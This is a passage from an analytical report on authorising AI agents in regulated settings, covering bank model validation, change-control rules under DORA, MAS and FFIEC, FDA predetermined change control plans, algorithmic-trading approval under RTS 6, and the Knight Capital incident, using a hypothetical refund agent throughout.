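The *American Banker* article on regulatory silence makes the boldest claim about validation, that fully testing an AI tool before deployment is "nearly impossible". It argues that providers continuously update their most advanced models and that users find applications the developers never expected.

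This is partly right, since an unannounced update leaves the validators' report out of date. But providers often let customers stay on a fixed version for a while, and a bank can require this in the contract, test the new version against the old one and switch when it is satisfied. The users' ingenuity is also less of a threat here than the article suggests, because the refund agent has one job and the bank can restrict its tools to that job. An office assistant that staff use for all sorts of tasks is much harder to validate.

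The difficulty for the refund agent is more one of time and money. If the provider retires each version after six months and a full validation takes two months, the validators will spend a third of every year on this one agent. They will be tempted to approve updates the provider calls minor with little scrutiny. A bank needs an agreed way to decide which updates require a full validation, and the procedures for approving changes in advance are partly meant to provide one.

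Banks have long had trouble understanding how the models they buy work. SR 26-2 notes that a vendor may withhold code, data or methods, but states that the bank should still understand the product as well as it can, validate it and monitor its results. The agencies are separately rewriting their guidance on suppliers. Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) describes the proposal as principles-based and non-binding, with comments due by 16 December.

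The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for retail banks, asks in *The Mythos moment and what it means for banking* whether banks could make up for less certainty before deployment with continuous monitoring, ongoing audit and automatic "circuit breakers". This makes sense for overpayments. If a new version starts refunding £200 where £40 is due, the daily total will jump and the payment system can stop the agent by lunchtime. But a circuit breaker, like a cumulative limit, does nothing for customers who receive too little, so testing before deployment matters most for underpayments.

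### What the bank has approved

A usable approval for the refund agent might allow the bank to use this version of the agent, with these instructions and these six tools, to decide fee complaints from existing personal customers when the refund is £250 or less and no clerk reviews the payment. It would exclude customers in financial difficulty, require a person to rework a sample of cases every month, and lapse if anything material changed.

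The person who signs the approval, probably the head of model risk, confirms that the tests support using the agent in this way. Customer service still has to grant the authority to pay refunds, and normally neither the head of model risk nor the lead validator can issue a £40 refund. The approval also doesn't settle how much the bank is prepared to pay out in a month, or whether customer service wants to run an agent at all.

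If the head of customer service signs a mandate for an agent that nobody has validated, the agent has authority to pay, but the bank has no good reason to think it will pay the right amounts. The mandate can be narrower than the model's approval but should never be wider. For example, validators might be satisfied with the agent's calculations up to £1,000, while the head of customer service lets it pay only up to £250 and has clerks approve the rest.

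Nothing in SR 26-2 or SS1/23 requires a person to approve each output. Model approval has always applied to classes of outputs, and validators do not read every credit score. One written authorisation for all refunds up to £250 is therefore compatible with model risk management, and the bank could put the approval and the mandate in a single document. That document would need two signatures, because the manager who wants to use the agent is not independent enough to judge whether it has passed its tests. It should state what each signature covers. If the head of customer service later raises the limit to £400, the agent immediately gains authority to make larger payments, but the validators have tested it working without a clerk only on refunds up to £250. A clerk should keep approving refunds above £250 until the validators have tested the agent on those too.

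## Authorising changes in advance

The refund agent's approval covers one version of the agent, so somebody has to decide who may change it and whether the approval still applies afterwards. Banks decide this through change control, which also governs what a coding agent may do to their systems. They have long let a single approval cover every repetition of some changes, and American makers of medical devices can now do something similar.

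### Changes to an agent and changes by an agent

A bank can change the refund agent by replacing its model, editing its instructions, adding a tool or letting it read more data. Not all of these look like software changes. A team leader in customer service might spend ten seconds on a settings page adding "be generous with long-standing customers" to the instructions, without involving an engineer, and that could alter thousands of refunds.

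An agent can also change the bank's systems. Suppose the bank has a second agent for maintenance, which renews security certificates, updates software libraries, restarts stopped services and fixes small bugs. A mandate for this agent would permit it to change code and settings. The refund agent doesn't need that permission, because a £40 refund changes a customer's balance but not the software.

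If the maintenance agent edits the refund agent's instructions, the bank has to approve the edit and check whether the earlier approval of the refund agent still holds. It would be simpler to block the maintenance agent from editing any agent's instructions, including its own.

### Standard, normal and emergency changes

Most large IT departments sort changes into three categories, which come from ITIL, a widely used set of practices for running IT services. A standard change is low-risk and repeatable, and the firm authorises it once, in advance, rather than each time it is made. Each normal change needs its own assessment and approval. An emergency change can't wait for the usual process, for example because criminals are already exploiting the flaw it fixes.

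Renewing a security certificate is a typical standard change. A bank may do it 300 times a month, always with the same steps. Whoever approved the procedure has already approved every renewal, so no one needs to meet about each one. Standard changes are therefore effectively class-level mandates, and banks were using them long before they had AI agents.

The approver of a standard change knows the steps beforehand, but an agent chooses its own. "Restart the complaints service if it stops responding, at most three times an hour" describes a repeatable change, whether a person or an agent carries it out. "Fix bugs in the complaints service" states only a goal. A fix could correct a spelling mistake or rewrite the fee calculation, so the approver doesn't know what changes they are accepting.

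Some bug fixes and updates can still qualify for advance authorisation if a simple program can check that they belong to the class. A bank could let the maintenance agent install a minor update to a software library if the agent changes only the file that lists version numbers and every existing test passes. The bank should also limit how many machines the agent updates in one night, because a faulty update that is a nuisance on 20 servers could close the bank if installed on 400, even though each installation is low-risk by itself.

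### What the European Union requires

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks and most other financial firms since January 2025. It does not cover the hypothetical British bank, but it would cover an EU subsidiary. DORA requires firms to have procedures for managing changes to their technology, and Article 17 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024) lists what the procedures must contain.

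Article 17 covers "all changes" to software, hardware, systems and security settings. The people who approve a change must be independent of those who request it and those who make it. The firm must also:

- check that the change meets its security requirements
- test it in a controlled way
- record its purpose, scope, timeline and expected outcome
- have a way to abandon or reverse it

For emergency changes, the firm needs procedures to assess and approve them after it has made them.

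Article 17 probably allows standard changes, provided that an independent function approved the class and the bank still tests, records and can reverse each change. The article does not mention standard changes, and a strict supervisor could argue that it leaves no room for them, since the regulation's preamble warns that changes carry risk "regardless of their scale" and only emergency changes get special treatment. But emergency changes need an exception because their approval comes late, whereas a standard change is already approved when the work starts. Article 17 also separates functions, meaning parts of the organisation, and does not require a fresh decision on every change.

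The team leader's edit to the refund agent's instructions could fail the independence requirement, because the same person wanted, wrote and implemented the change. The edit isn't exempt just because the settings page belongs to customer service. Under Article 16, the European Commission's testing rules also apply to systems that staff outside the IT department develop or manage, in proportion to the risk.

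Changes to data access have their own rules. Firms must give each system that uses their information a unique identity, grant access only where it is needed, and avoid combinations of rights that would let someone bypass a control. They must review access rights at least once a year, or every six months for systems that support critical or important functions. If an administrator lets the refund agent read mortgage records for a one-off project, the firm should find this at the next review, but that could be six months or more away.

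### The American handbook and Singapore's guidelines

American bank examiners work from a handbook by the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), through which regulators coordinate their inspections. In August 2024 the council issued a new booklet on developing, buying and maintaining technology, including governance and change management, according to *Financial Regulators Update Examiner Guidance* (2024) from the NCUA, the credit union regulator. Compliance Alliance, a bank compliance service, points out that the booklet imposes no new requirements on banks.

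The 2004 FFIEC edition that it replaced was already fairly flexible. Its *Maintenance* chapter called for approval and documentation of all changes, but let a bank use different procedures for different systems or business lines. An American bank could therefore already have had a light procedure for certificates and a heavy one for payment software. This flexibility is useful for a maintenance agent, but the bank has to persuade its examiner that it put each change under the right procedure.

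Singapore is moving from guidelines towards binding rules. The Monetary Authority of Singapore's (MAS) technology-risk guidelines date from January 2021. In the draft version, MAS told firms to keep development, testing and operations separate even where teams release software continuously, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS proposes revisions to Technology Risk Management Guidelines*.

In June 2026 the authority proposed to go further, after finding that poor change management had led to a significant number of IT incidents. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS consults on proposed amendments to notices on technology risk management* (2026) describes the proposal, under which firms would have to assess the risks of each change beforehand, including its effects on connected systems. They would also have to test every change to a critical system before it goes live, and have a way to recover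 if it fails. The rules would apply 12 months after the authority publishes the final text.

The proposal concerns testing and recovery more than who signs off, so it leaves room for standard changes. ASIFMA (2026), a securities industry trade association with over 150 member firms in Asia, still considers it too strict. It replied that some administrative tasks, such as deleting user accounts, removing gateways and restarting infrastructure, are impractical to test in advance, and asked for exemptions based on risk.

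Exempting small, repetitive jobs from the test is reasonable when an engineer restarts one server. But these are also the first jobs a bank would give a maintenance agent, and the exemption would then allow changes that are neither tested nor reviewed by a person. A bank that skips the test should at least limit how many accounts the agent can delete in an hour and keep deleted accounts recoverable for a month.

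Singapore's banks are also stricter about emergency changes than the EU, whose rules allow approval afterwards. The Association of Banks in Singapore's *Advisory on IT Change Management Best Practice in Financial and Insurance Institutions* says firms should define what counts as an emergency change, test such changes adequately and have the right people authorise them, even at short notice.

According to Digital Policy Alert, the authority adopted its AI risk guidelines, first proposed in November 2025, on 7 October 2026, with oversight requirements to apply a year later and AI life-cycle requirements in October 2028. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* notes that the draft's life-cycle controls included change management and AI from outside suppliers. Singapore's banks have nearly two years before the life-cycle requirements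 apply, and some will replace their agents' models several times in that period.

### When the code doubles and the reviewers don't

All of these regimes rely on someone checking changes before they go live. For software, that usually means code review, in which a colleague reads a proposed change (a "pull request") before it is added to the shared code. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance judges that AI is weakening manual review, and some measurements now support this.

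*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports on 802 developers at an unnamed software company. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told staff to use AI to double the number of code changes per engineer within a year, and they did so in ten months. The average active developer proposed 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers can't say exactly how much of this 2.09-fold increase came from AI, but they estimate that AI accounted for at least a 1.5-fold increase.

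The company's total number of changes grew even faster, to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so the number of changes per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19% to 84%. These figures imply that about nine times as many changes as before had no human review.

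The remaining reviews were often less detailed too. The share of changes on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the typical reviewer gave twice as many approvals without comment. The total number of changes grew so much that the number with comments still rose by about two-thirds, so people had not simply stopped reading. But a bank that counts approvals would see a healthy rise and miss the fall in the share of changes with comments.

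The measures showed no large drop in code quality. The share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to fix a bug than to add a feature. The researchers warn that these measures miss incidents, many defects and the cost of maintaining the code.

This was one company with generous AI budgets, and it was not a bank. Other evidence suggests a similar but less dramatic pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of the changes with no detectable AI use, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower. By June 2026, reviewers wrote less than half as many comments per line as in early 2024, even on code with no detectable AI use.

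He and colleagues advise firms to plan review capacity along with output, decide in advance which changes may go through without a human reviewer, and monitor what people no longer read. This amounts to defining standard changes. Instead, nearly a third of the company's changes came to have no human review, and late in the study it began sending some through AI review and automatic approval. A European bank could do that only if it could show where the independent approval came from.

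### Can a second agent approve the first one's work?

A bank might try to meet the independence rule by having one agent write code and another approve it. Article 17 doesn't explicitly rule this out, because it requires independent "functions" without mentioning people. The reviewing agent also has no financial incentive to approve code in time for a release.

The reviewing agent may make the same mistakes as the maintenance agent. Suppose the maintenance agent makes 1,000 changes a month and 20 contain a serious fault. A reviewer that catches 90% of faults would miss two. But if the reviewing agent runs on the same model, it might miss ten of the faults for the same reason that the maintenance agent made them. If it caught 90% of the other ten, 11 faulty changes would get through each month, when the bank expected two. Using a different provider's model should help, but the bank could only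 measure how much by testing the reviewer with deliberately planted faults.

The other problem is that the development team may control the reviewing agent. The European Commission gives preventing conflicts of interest as a reason for separating these functions. If the development team can edit the reviewing agent's instructions, it can tell the agent to stop blocking releases over minor security warnings. The team that wants the change then still decides whether it passes, even though the two agents are separate programs.

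A reviewing agent is best treated as a tool of the function that controls it, so the change-approval team should control the agent's instructions, give it a separate account that cannot edit code, and name a person who answers for its decisions. The agent can then check whether a change belongs to a class the team has already approved. A person should still decide on any other change, because nobody on the team has agreed to it yet.

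Regulators have begun to consider these automated checks. In July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore published a framework in which firms assess an agent's actions just before it carries them out. But Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) stresses that the framework is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, so a bank can't cite it as proof that a second agent is enough.

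### Agreeing a device's future changes with the regulator

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. A maker normally has to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This works less well for software that improves with each round of training than for hardware such as a hip implant. In December 2022 Congress therefore allowed makers to submit a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA authorises together with the device. The maker can then make the changes described in the plan without a new application.

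The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains how advance authorisation works for AI. The agency reissued the guidance in August 2025, and *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes the same mechanism in the newer version. A plan has three parts.

The description of modifications lists each change the maker plans to make. The FDA wants a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test. The maker also states how often it expects to make them, whether software will make them automatically, and whether they will be the same on every device or adapted separately at each hospital.

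The modification protocol sets out how the maker will carry out and test each change. It covers data, retraining, performance evaluation, and how the update reaches users. The maker has to set the pass mark beforehand, so it can't decide afterwards that a disappointing result is good enough.

The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the planned changes and explains how the tests will keep those risks under control.

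The FDA's guidance uses AI monitoring software for intensive care as an example, according to StarFish Medical, an engineering firm. Suppose the maker of such a monitor wants to reduce false alarms. In its description, the maker might propose retraining the model every year on new recordings of the same vital signs. Its protocol might require at least 20% fewer false alarms on recordings from hospitals that supplied no training data, with no increase in missed emergencies. The impact assessment would cover the risk that the retrained monitor fails to sound an alarm for some group of patients, such as those with pacemakers. If the retrained model cuts false alarms by 30% but misses more emergencies, the maker can't release it under the plan.

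The FDA also accepts some changes to a device's inputs, such as data from another make of scanner, and some that adapt it to a particular group within the original patient population. A plan cannot change the device's intended use, and usually cannot change the conditions or patients the device is for. The monitor's maker needs a new application if it wants the monitor to recommend drug doses. It will probably also need one if a planned change departs from the protocol, or if it wants to alter the plan itself. A maker that departs from its plan risks having the device seized.

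Predetermined change control plans are optional, and by November 2024 the FDA had authorised them through all three of its main routes to market, Healthcare Dive reported. It had not by then authorised any AI device that keeps adapting in use. The FDA was also consulting on similar plans for devices of every kind in its *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024).

Britain and the EU have partly adopted the idea of authorising changes in advance. In 2023 Britain's MHRA agreed guiding principles with the FDA and Health Canada for plans that set out such changes, but the principles are not law. The MHRA's forthcoming draft guidance may go further. Under the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, a change to a high-risk system that keeps learning after sale does not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined the change in advance and documented it for the original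 conformity assessment. The provider then needs no new assessment under that act, but a device maker must still satisfy the EU's separate rules on medical devices.

A predetermined change control plan works better for AI than a typical standard change does. The approver of a standard change relies on knowing the steps, whereas the FDA relies largely on the test that the result must pass and doesn't need to know what the retrained model will look like inside. The FDA independently approves the class of changes, but the maker judges whether each update passes, so much depends on choosing the tests well.

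A bank could borrow the method for its refund agent. Its validators might agree in advance to accept a minor update from the same provider if the new version:

- gets the amount wrong in no more than 2% of 5,000 past complaints
- has no error rate above 4% for any type of account
- uses the same instructions and tools as before

That would spare the validators a two-month exercise for every small update. The limit for each account type matters most, because it guards against the concentrated errors that random checks tend to miss.

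### The provider changes the model overnight

At 2 a.m. on a Tuesday, a provider replaces the model behind the bank's refund agent and the hospital's renewal agent. The refund agent starts work at 8 a.m. At noon an engineer notices that its letters have become shorter and traces the change to the new model. By then the agent has paid about 960 refunds using a model that nobody at the bank has approved.

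The engineer should be able to stop the agent immediately, under authority the bank gave beforehand. If the provider still offers the old version, going back to it can be a standard change, and the agent could be working again within the hour. The agent's earlier approvals still apply because they covered that version. Someone in customer service should also rework a sample of the 960 refunds.

If the old version is no longer available, clerks take over the queue and the new version is handled as a normal change. Customer service requests it, engineers prepare it, and the validators test it for the approved use. The head of model risk then decides whether the bank may use it for that purpose. An independent change manager approves the release, and the head of customer service confirms that the mandate covers the new version. The bank may also have to reconsider the provider. The Monetary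 Authority of Singapore expects firms to repeat their risk evaluation after a significant change that affects a supplier's risk, according to Citi's *Global Trustee and Fiduciary Services Bite-Sized Issue 4 2026* (2026).

Although stopping the agent was an emergency, restarting it with an untested model isn't one as long as clerks can pay refunds, even slowly. Somebody will suggest calling the restart an emergency change anyway, because customers are waiting and approval could then come later.

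The European Commission requires suppliers' proprietary software to be tested before an EU bank puts it into live use. Article 17 also covers changes to systems, and the refund system plainly changed on Tuesday morning. A provider's argument that its model runs on its own computers, and that the bank never installed anything, would therefore be a poor defence for the bank. A fixed-version contract would have prevented the change.

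The hospital's position depends on whether the renewal agent is a medical device. Suppose it is a device, the hospital is in the United States, and the maker has an authorised plan that covers yearly retraining but not the provider's new model. If the new model could significantly affect the agent's safety or effectiveness, the maker needs the FDA's authorisation before it supplies the changed agent. Until then, either the maker has to restore the old model or the hospital has to send renewals back to doctors.

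The maker might have tried to include "any later version of the provider's model" in its plan. The FDA would probably find that too vague, because the maker can't describe a model that another company hasn't built yet. The FDA would be more likely to accept a specific replacement with a strict set of tests.

| Decision before the agent acts again | Refund agent at the bank | Renewal agent at the US hospital |
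|---|---|---|
| Go back to the old version | Duty engineer, under a standard change | Maker, if the old model is still available |
| Release the new version | Change manager, independent of the requesters and engineers | Maker if the plan covers it, otherwise the FDA if the change is significant |
| Use it for this task | Head of model risk, after validation | The hospital's AI committee or equivalent |
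| Let it act without a person | Head of customer service | Whoever authorised the renewals, where the law allows it |

FDA authorisation lets the maker supply the new version but doesn't oblige the hospital to use it. In England, the supplier's and the hospital's Clinical Safety Officers would also have to review the safety case again. If the renewal agent isn't a medical device, the FDA doesn't authorise it, and the hospital has to rely more on its own tests.

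### One authorisation for many changes

One written authorisation can cover a class of changes that an agent makes to a bank's systems. Banks already authorise standard changes this way, and nothing in the American or Singaporean material prohibits them. Article 17 would require the authorisation to come from a function that neither requests nor makes the changes. The bank would also have to test and record each change, though software can do much of this.

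The head of customer service therefore can't authorise the maintenance agent on their own, even for the complaints system, because they would be approving changes that their department wants. They can still sign the mandate for refunds, because no change rule requires approval of a £40 payment. That mandate should name the version of the agent it covers and state which updates, if any, the agent can receive without a new signature. Otherwise, the provider's next update may replace the agent that the head of customer service approved.

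## Trading algorithms as a precedent for approving a class

Financial firms already let software act thousands of times a day after one approval. A trading algorithm determines what to buy or sell, when, and at what price, without a person approving each order. But in Britain and the EU, a named person must approve the algorithm, and the firm must keep it within numeric limits, watch it trade and be able to stop it.

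Most of these duties come from the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), usually called RTS 6, which has applied since January 2018. Britain kept its own version after leaving the EU, and that version is still part of UK law, according to the FCA's *MiFID RTS 6* glossary entry.

### From approval to the yearly review

Article 5 of RTS 6 requires "a person designated by the senior management" to authorise each trading algorithm before the firm deploys it, and to authorise any substantial update. This applies only to algorithms that lead to the execution of orders, so an algorithm that suggests trades for a person to place by hand doesn't need this authorisation. RTS 6 therefore requires authorisation for the step from advising to acting, which is also the step that changed most for the refund agent.

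The firm first tests the algorithm away from its live systems. The tests should show that the algorithm doesn't behave in unintended ways or add to market disorder, and still works when markets are under stress. Before launch, the firm also limits how many instruments the algorithm may trade, how many orders it may send and at what price and value, how large its positions may grow, and how many trading venues it may use.

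Once the algorithm is live, software checks every order before it leaves the firm. It blocks orders whose price, value or volume is out of range, and caps the number of messages. After a set number of repeated executions, the system must switch itself off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. RTS 6 requires approval of individual orders only when the firm wants to send one that the software has blocked. The risk function must then verify the order, and a designated individual must authorise it.

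The "kill functionality" lets the firm immediately cancel any or all unexecuted orders. To use it well, the firm must know which algorithm and which trader sent each order. The trader in charge and an independent risk team monitor trading in real time, and alerts must reach them within five seconds.

Every year the risk function reviews the algorithms and the firm's process for approving them, then writes a report that senior management approves. As part of this review, the firm tests its systems at twice the highest volumes of the past six months.

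### The certified approver in Britain

Britain also regulates the person who approves a trading algorithm. Under the FCA's rules as of April 2026, approving the deployment of an algorithm, or an amendment to one, is a "certification function". The firm must certify every year that the approver is fit and proper for the job, but the approver need not be a senior manager and the regulator doesn't vet them. The rules cover algorithms the firm buys as well as those it builds.

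The FCA also specifies who counts as having approved a decision when several people sign it off. If they sign off different aspects, each of them counts. If people at different levels sign off the same aspect, only the most senior counts, unless the firm's procedures let that person sign without a detailed review, in which case both the junior and the senior person count. A rule like this would have made it harder for either signatory at the imaginary hospital to assume that the other was the real approver, though it wouldn't have established who could let the renewal agent act alone.

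Nobody needs certification specifically to approve an AI agent that handles refunds. The FCA lists complaints handling among the units whose head may need certification, so the head of customer service may well be certified, but that certification would be for managing people.

Banks also follow SS5/18, in which the PRA (2018) expects them to record responsibility for algorithmic trading in a senior manager's Statement of Responsibilities. Each algorithm needs an owner, and people who did not develop it must test it. Before approval, the trading desk, risk management and other relevant functions each sign off the risks in their own area. The bank then records the approval's scope in an inventory, by region, asset class, instrument, desk and portfolio, along with any restrictions. With the numeric limits added, an inventory entry would closely resemble a class-level mandate.

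The bank also keeps an inventory of its risk controls, which records each control's current setting, who may change it, and any other values it can take without a new authorisation. The bank could do the same for the refund agent's £2 million monthly limit, deciding beforehand that a duty manager may raise it to £2.5 million and that anything higher needs approval from the head of customer service. If an executive then phoned to ask for £10 million, staff would already have a written rule to follow.

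The PRA counts any variation of an algorithm, such as a version for another region, as a new algorithm that needs its own tests and approval. Firms also shouldn't split a significant change into small pieces that get lighter testing. The EU's markets regulator, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), has a similar concern. Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence* reports that ESMA, in a February 2026 briefing, treats "any modification that may alter the behaviour, risk profile, or compliance posture" of an algorithm as material, and tells firms to consider whether small changes add up to a material change.

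Firms seem to manage this reasonably well. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten trading firms and found that most had a clear definition of a material change. Some required a senior manager to approve every change, even minor ones, and some checked for material changes that staff had wrongly classed as minor. The review also found weaknesses that are familiar from AI agents. Some inventories didn't name the people allowed to operate each algorithm, and firms that used other companies' algorithms relied on the vendors' simulation tests.

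### The American chief executive's certificate

The US rule focuses on the controls around an algorithm and doesn't require a named person to approve each algorithm. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted *Market Access Rule 15c3-5* in November 2010 for brokers with direct access to the markets. A broker's systems must reject orders that would exceed pre-set credit or capital thresholds, that fall outside sensible price or size limits, or that look like duplicates. The broker must keep these financial controls under its direct and exclusive control.

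At least once a year, the broker reviews whether its controls work. The chief executive then has to certify that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place. The certification covers the whole system of limits, and the chief executive may never have heard of a particular algorithm that trades within them.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. One morning, its order router made unintended trades for about 45 minutes, and Knight eventually lost over $460 million. The account below follows the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied.

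The New York Stock Exchange was launching a programme for retail orders that day, and Knight had written new code for its router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones for the exchanges. The new code was meant to replace a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had left on its servers. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on.

Power Peg had become dangerous in the meantime. It originally stopped sending small orders once a counter showed the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the router and didn't test Power Peg again.

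From 27 July, Knight installed the new code in stages. A technician failed to copy it to one of the eight servers, and nobody noticed, because Knight had no written procedure that required a second person to check.

On the morning of 1 August, before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails about an error that mentioned Power Peg. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Seven servers then handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending orders to fill customer orders that were already complete.

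Knight's technicians tried to find the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and Power Peg started on those too.

By the end, 212 customer orders had produced over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight had net purchases of about $3.5 billion in 80 of the stocks and net short sales of about $3.15 billion in the other 74.

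The SEC found that several ordinary controls were missing:

- The router did not compare the orders it sent out with those that had come in.
- The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop any orders.
- The main risk monitor raised no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so staff had to know them.
- Technicians had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

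The chief executive's certificate was defective too. Signed in March 2012, it stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, when it should have stated that the controls did comply. The chief executive hadn't noticed this drafting mistake, and eight senior employees had signed supporting statements with a similar error. Better wording alone wouldn't have stopped any trades. More seriously, the reviews behind the certificate had never considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011 when a trading desk used test data by mistake, but it had fixed only that problem.

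Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

Nobody at Knight decided to run Power Peg when the firm meant to run its new code. A bank that approves one version of its refund agent therefore also has to check that this version is the one running everywhere. Pre-approving a return to an old version as a standard change is usually sensible, but at Knight, going back to the old version spread the fault. The bank should stop the agent first, and return only to a version that it has tested with its current settings.

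### What carries over to the refund agent

The named approver and the duty to approve again after a material change both transfer easily. So do most of the numeric controls, as these possible settings suggest:

| Control on a trading algorithm | Possible version for fee refunds |
|---|---|
| Price limits | Refund no larger than the fee the customer paid |
| Maximum order value | £250 a refund |
| Maximum number of messages | 20 refunds a minute |
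| Switch-off after repeated executions | Agent stops after a third refund to one account in a month, until a named person restarts it |
| Kill functionality | Cancel every refund not yet paid |

These controls would work better for refunds than for trading in one respect, because the refund agent is slow. At its usual four refunds a minute, it could pay out at most £45,000 in 45 minutes. Even at 20 a minute, it could pay out at most £225,000 in that time. In both settings, the kill functionality can't reverse trades already executed or refunds already paid.

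Other parts of the comparison are weaker. A trading algorithm can take few kinds of action, and nearly everything about an order is a number or a choice from a list, so the firm can limit each part. The refund agent also writes letters, and no numeric limit will catch a polite letter that wrongly tells a customer the bank's decision is final. The bank could restrict the agent to letters that staff have already approved, which would make writing to a customer more like placing an order, but some of the letters would be very stiff.

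Trading results are also quick to measure. RTS 6 expects a firm to be able to calculate its outstanding exposure in real time, so a large unwanted position can set off an alarm within seconds, though the Knight case shows that firms don't always build one. An underpaid refund sets off no such alarm, and a wrongly renewed medicine may do its harm weeks later. Real-time alerts are of little use if nobody will recognise the error until long afterwards.

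The other difficulty is that an AI agent is harder to test on past cases. A trading firm can run an algorithm against recorded market data, and the FCA found that some firms chose stressful periods and added new ones as they happened. If the algorithm follows fixed rules, the same data will produce the same orders. An AI agent's behaviour can vary, and if it asks the customer a question that the original clerk didn't ask, the old file won't contain the answer.

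But replay is imperfect in trading too, because recorded prices don't react to the algorithm's orders. The bank can still run each of its 5,000 past complaints ten times and count how often the agent gets the amount wrong. This gives a useful error rate for complaints like those in the file, though it is weaker evidence than a trading firm gets from a fixed algorithm.

### Is the same regime enough?

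EU supervisors already apply the same regime to AI agents that trade. According to Macfarlanes, ESMA reads "algorithmic trading" broadly, so the term can cover a system even if a person authorises its orders before they go out. Firms should cover their use of AI in the yearly self-assessment. When they set order limits, they should consider whether the trading signals come from technology that can give different answers to the same input.

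The argument for stopping at hard limits is that they work however the agent reasons. *Type-Checked Compliance* (2026) proposes an extreme version, in which a firm writes the limits of the US market access rule in Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs. The gateway then rejects any order that it can't prove to be within those limits.

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) offers some experimental support. In a simulated market with 400 agents, two controls, a set of hard limits and a fast emergency path that doesn't wait for the language model, removed the crashes that the agents caused or amplified. This held for all three language models tested. The emergency path matters because one of the trading systems took more than four minutes to reach a decision, nearly a tenth of the time that Knight's failure lasted. However, numeric limits are best at catching failures like crashes,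 so the experiment can't show that they would catch a misleading letter.

Research on trading agents also offers limited practical detail to copy. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of this research, found that papers often mention position limits and kill switches but rarely specify them well enough for others to reproduce.

Others think AI agents are fundamentally different from trading algorithms. Aldridge and colleagues argue that trading rules assume that systems are fairly static and that a firm can trace decisions to particular people. They also worry about agents that share work and jointly produce a result nobody chose, as the bank's sorting agent and refund agent did. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that kill switches may fail because someone has to specify in advance what should trigger them, and that a rollback needs a safe state to return to.

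Knight had the last two problems with ordinary software. It had no automatic trigger for the failure that occurred, and its attempted rollback made things worse. These difficulties are real, but they look more like differences of degree than of kind. A person can also use a manual stop control when something merely looks odd, even if no one foresaw the failure. The PRA expects firms to have both manual and automatic stop controls, and to require a person to restart trading. The point about interaction is harder to answer, since the usual approval covers one algorithm at a time.

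The Bank of England has sided partly with those who want new rules. Sarah Breeden, its deputy governor for financial stability, said last June, "Our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents", according to Banking Exchange's *Bank of England warns AI agents could need new rules*. She also thought it unrealistic to rely on a person in the loop for every action, and worried that many agents might react alike to the same event. Euronext carried a report that the Bank was considering circuit breakers or kill switches for the whole market. No single firm's approver can see the risk of agents reacting alike build up across the market, so that risk is a good argument for controls above the level of the firm, but a weak one against approving a class of actions within it.

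The same-regime view is therefore persuasive for amounts, rates and stopping, but much less persuasive for actions whose quality nobody can express as a number. For those actions, the bank has to narrow the class or have people redo a sample.

### One authorisation for every trade

RTS 6 doesn't require anyone to approve each order that stays within the limits, so one written authorisation can cover every such trade an algorithm makes. The designated person could also sign one for an AI trading agent. A British bank would also need the other functions' sign-offs, and would first have to record the scope and put the limits in place. In the United States, the authorisation would be useful evidence, but the chief executive would still have to certify the controls each year.

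Like the refund mandate, the authorisation would have to specify a version. Under ESMA's definition, a new underlying model would probably require new tests, and the designated person would have to authorise any substantial update.

None of these rules apply to the refund agent, because it doesn't trade. The head of customer service can still cite them as evidence that regulators accept approval of a class of actions that has numeric limits, live monitoring and a working stop control. But the bank would have to explain how it finds underpaid customers, because the trading rules weren't written to address that.

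## Standing authority in medicine

Medicine also lets one signature cover many actions, including the treatment of patients the signatory will never meet. For example, a nurse can vaccinate patients under a document that a doctor signed months earlier. Such documents limit the treatment about as strictly as a trading firm limits its orders. They also limit who may act, and until recently they authorized only people.

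### Patient group directions

In the UK, a prescription-only medicine normally requires a prescription for the individual patient from a doctor or another authorised prescriber. As an exception, a patient group direction under the Human Medicines Regulations 2012 allows certain professionals to supply or administer a medicine to any patient who meets its criteria. A sexual health clinic might use one for emergency contraception, so that a nurse can supply the tablet without finding a doctor.

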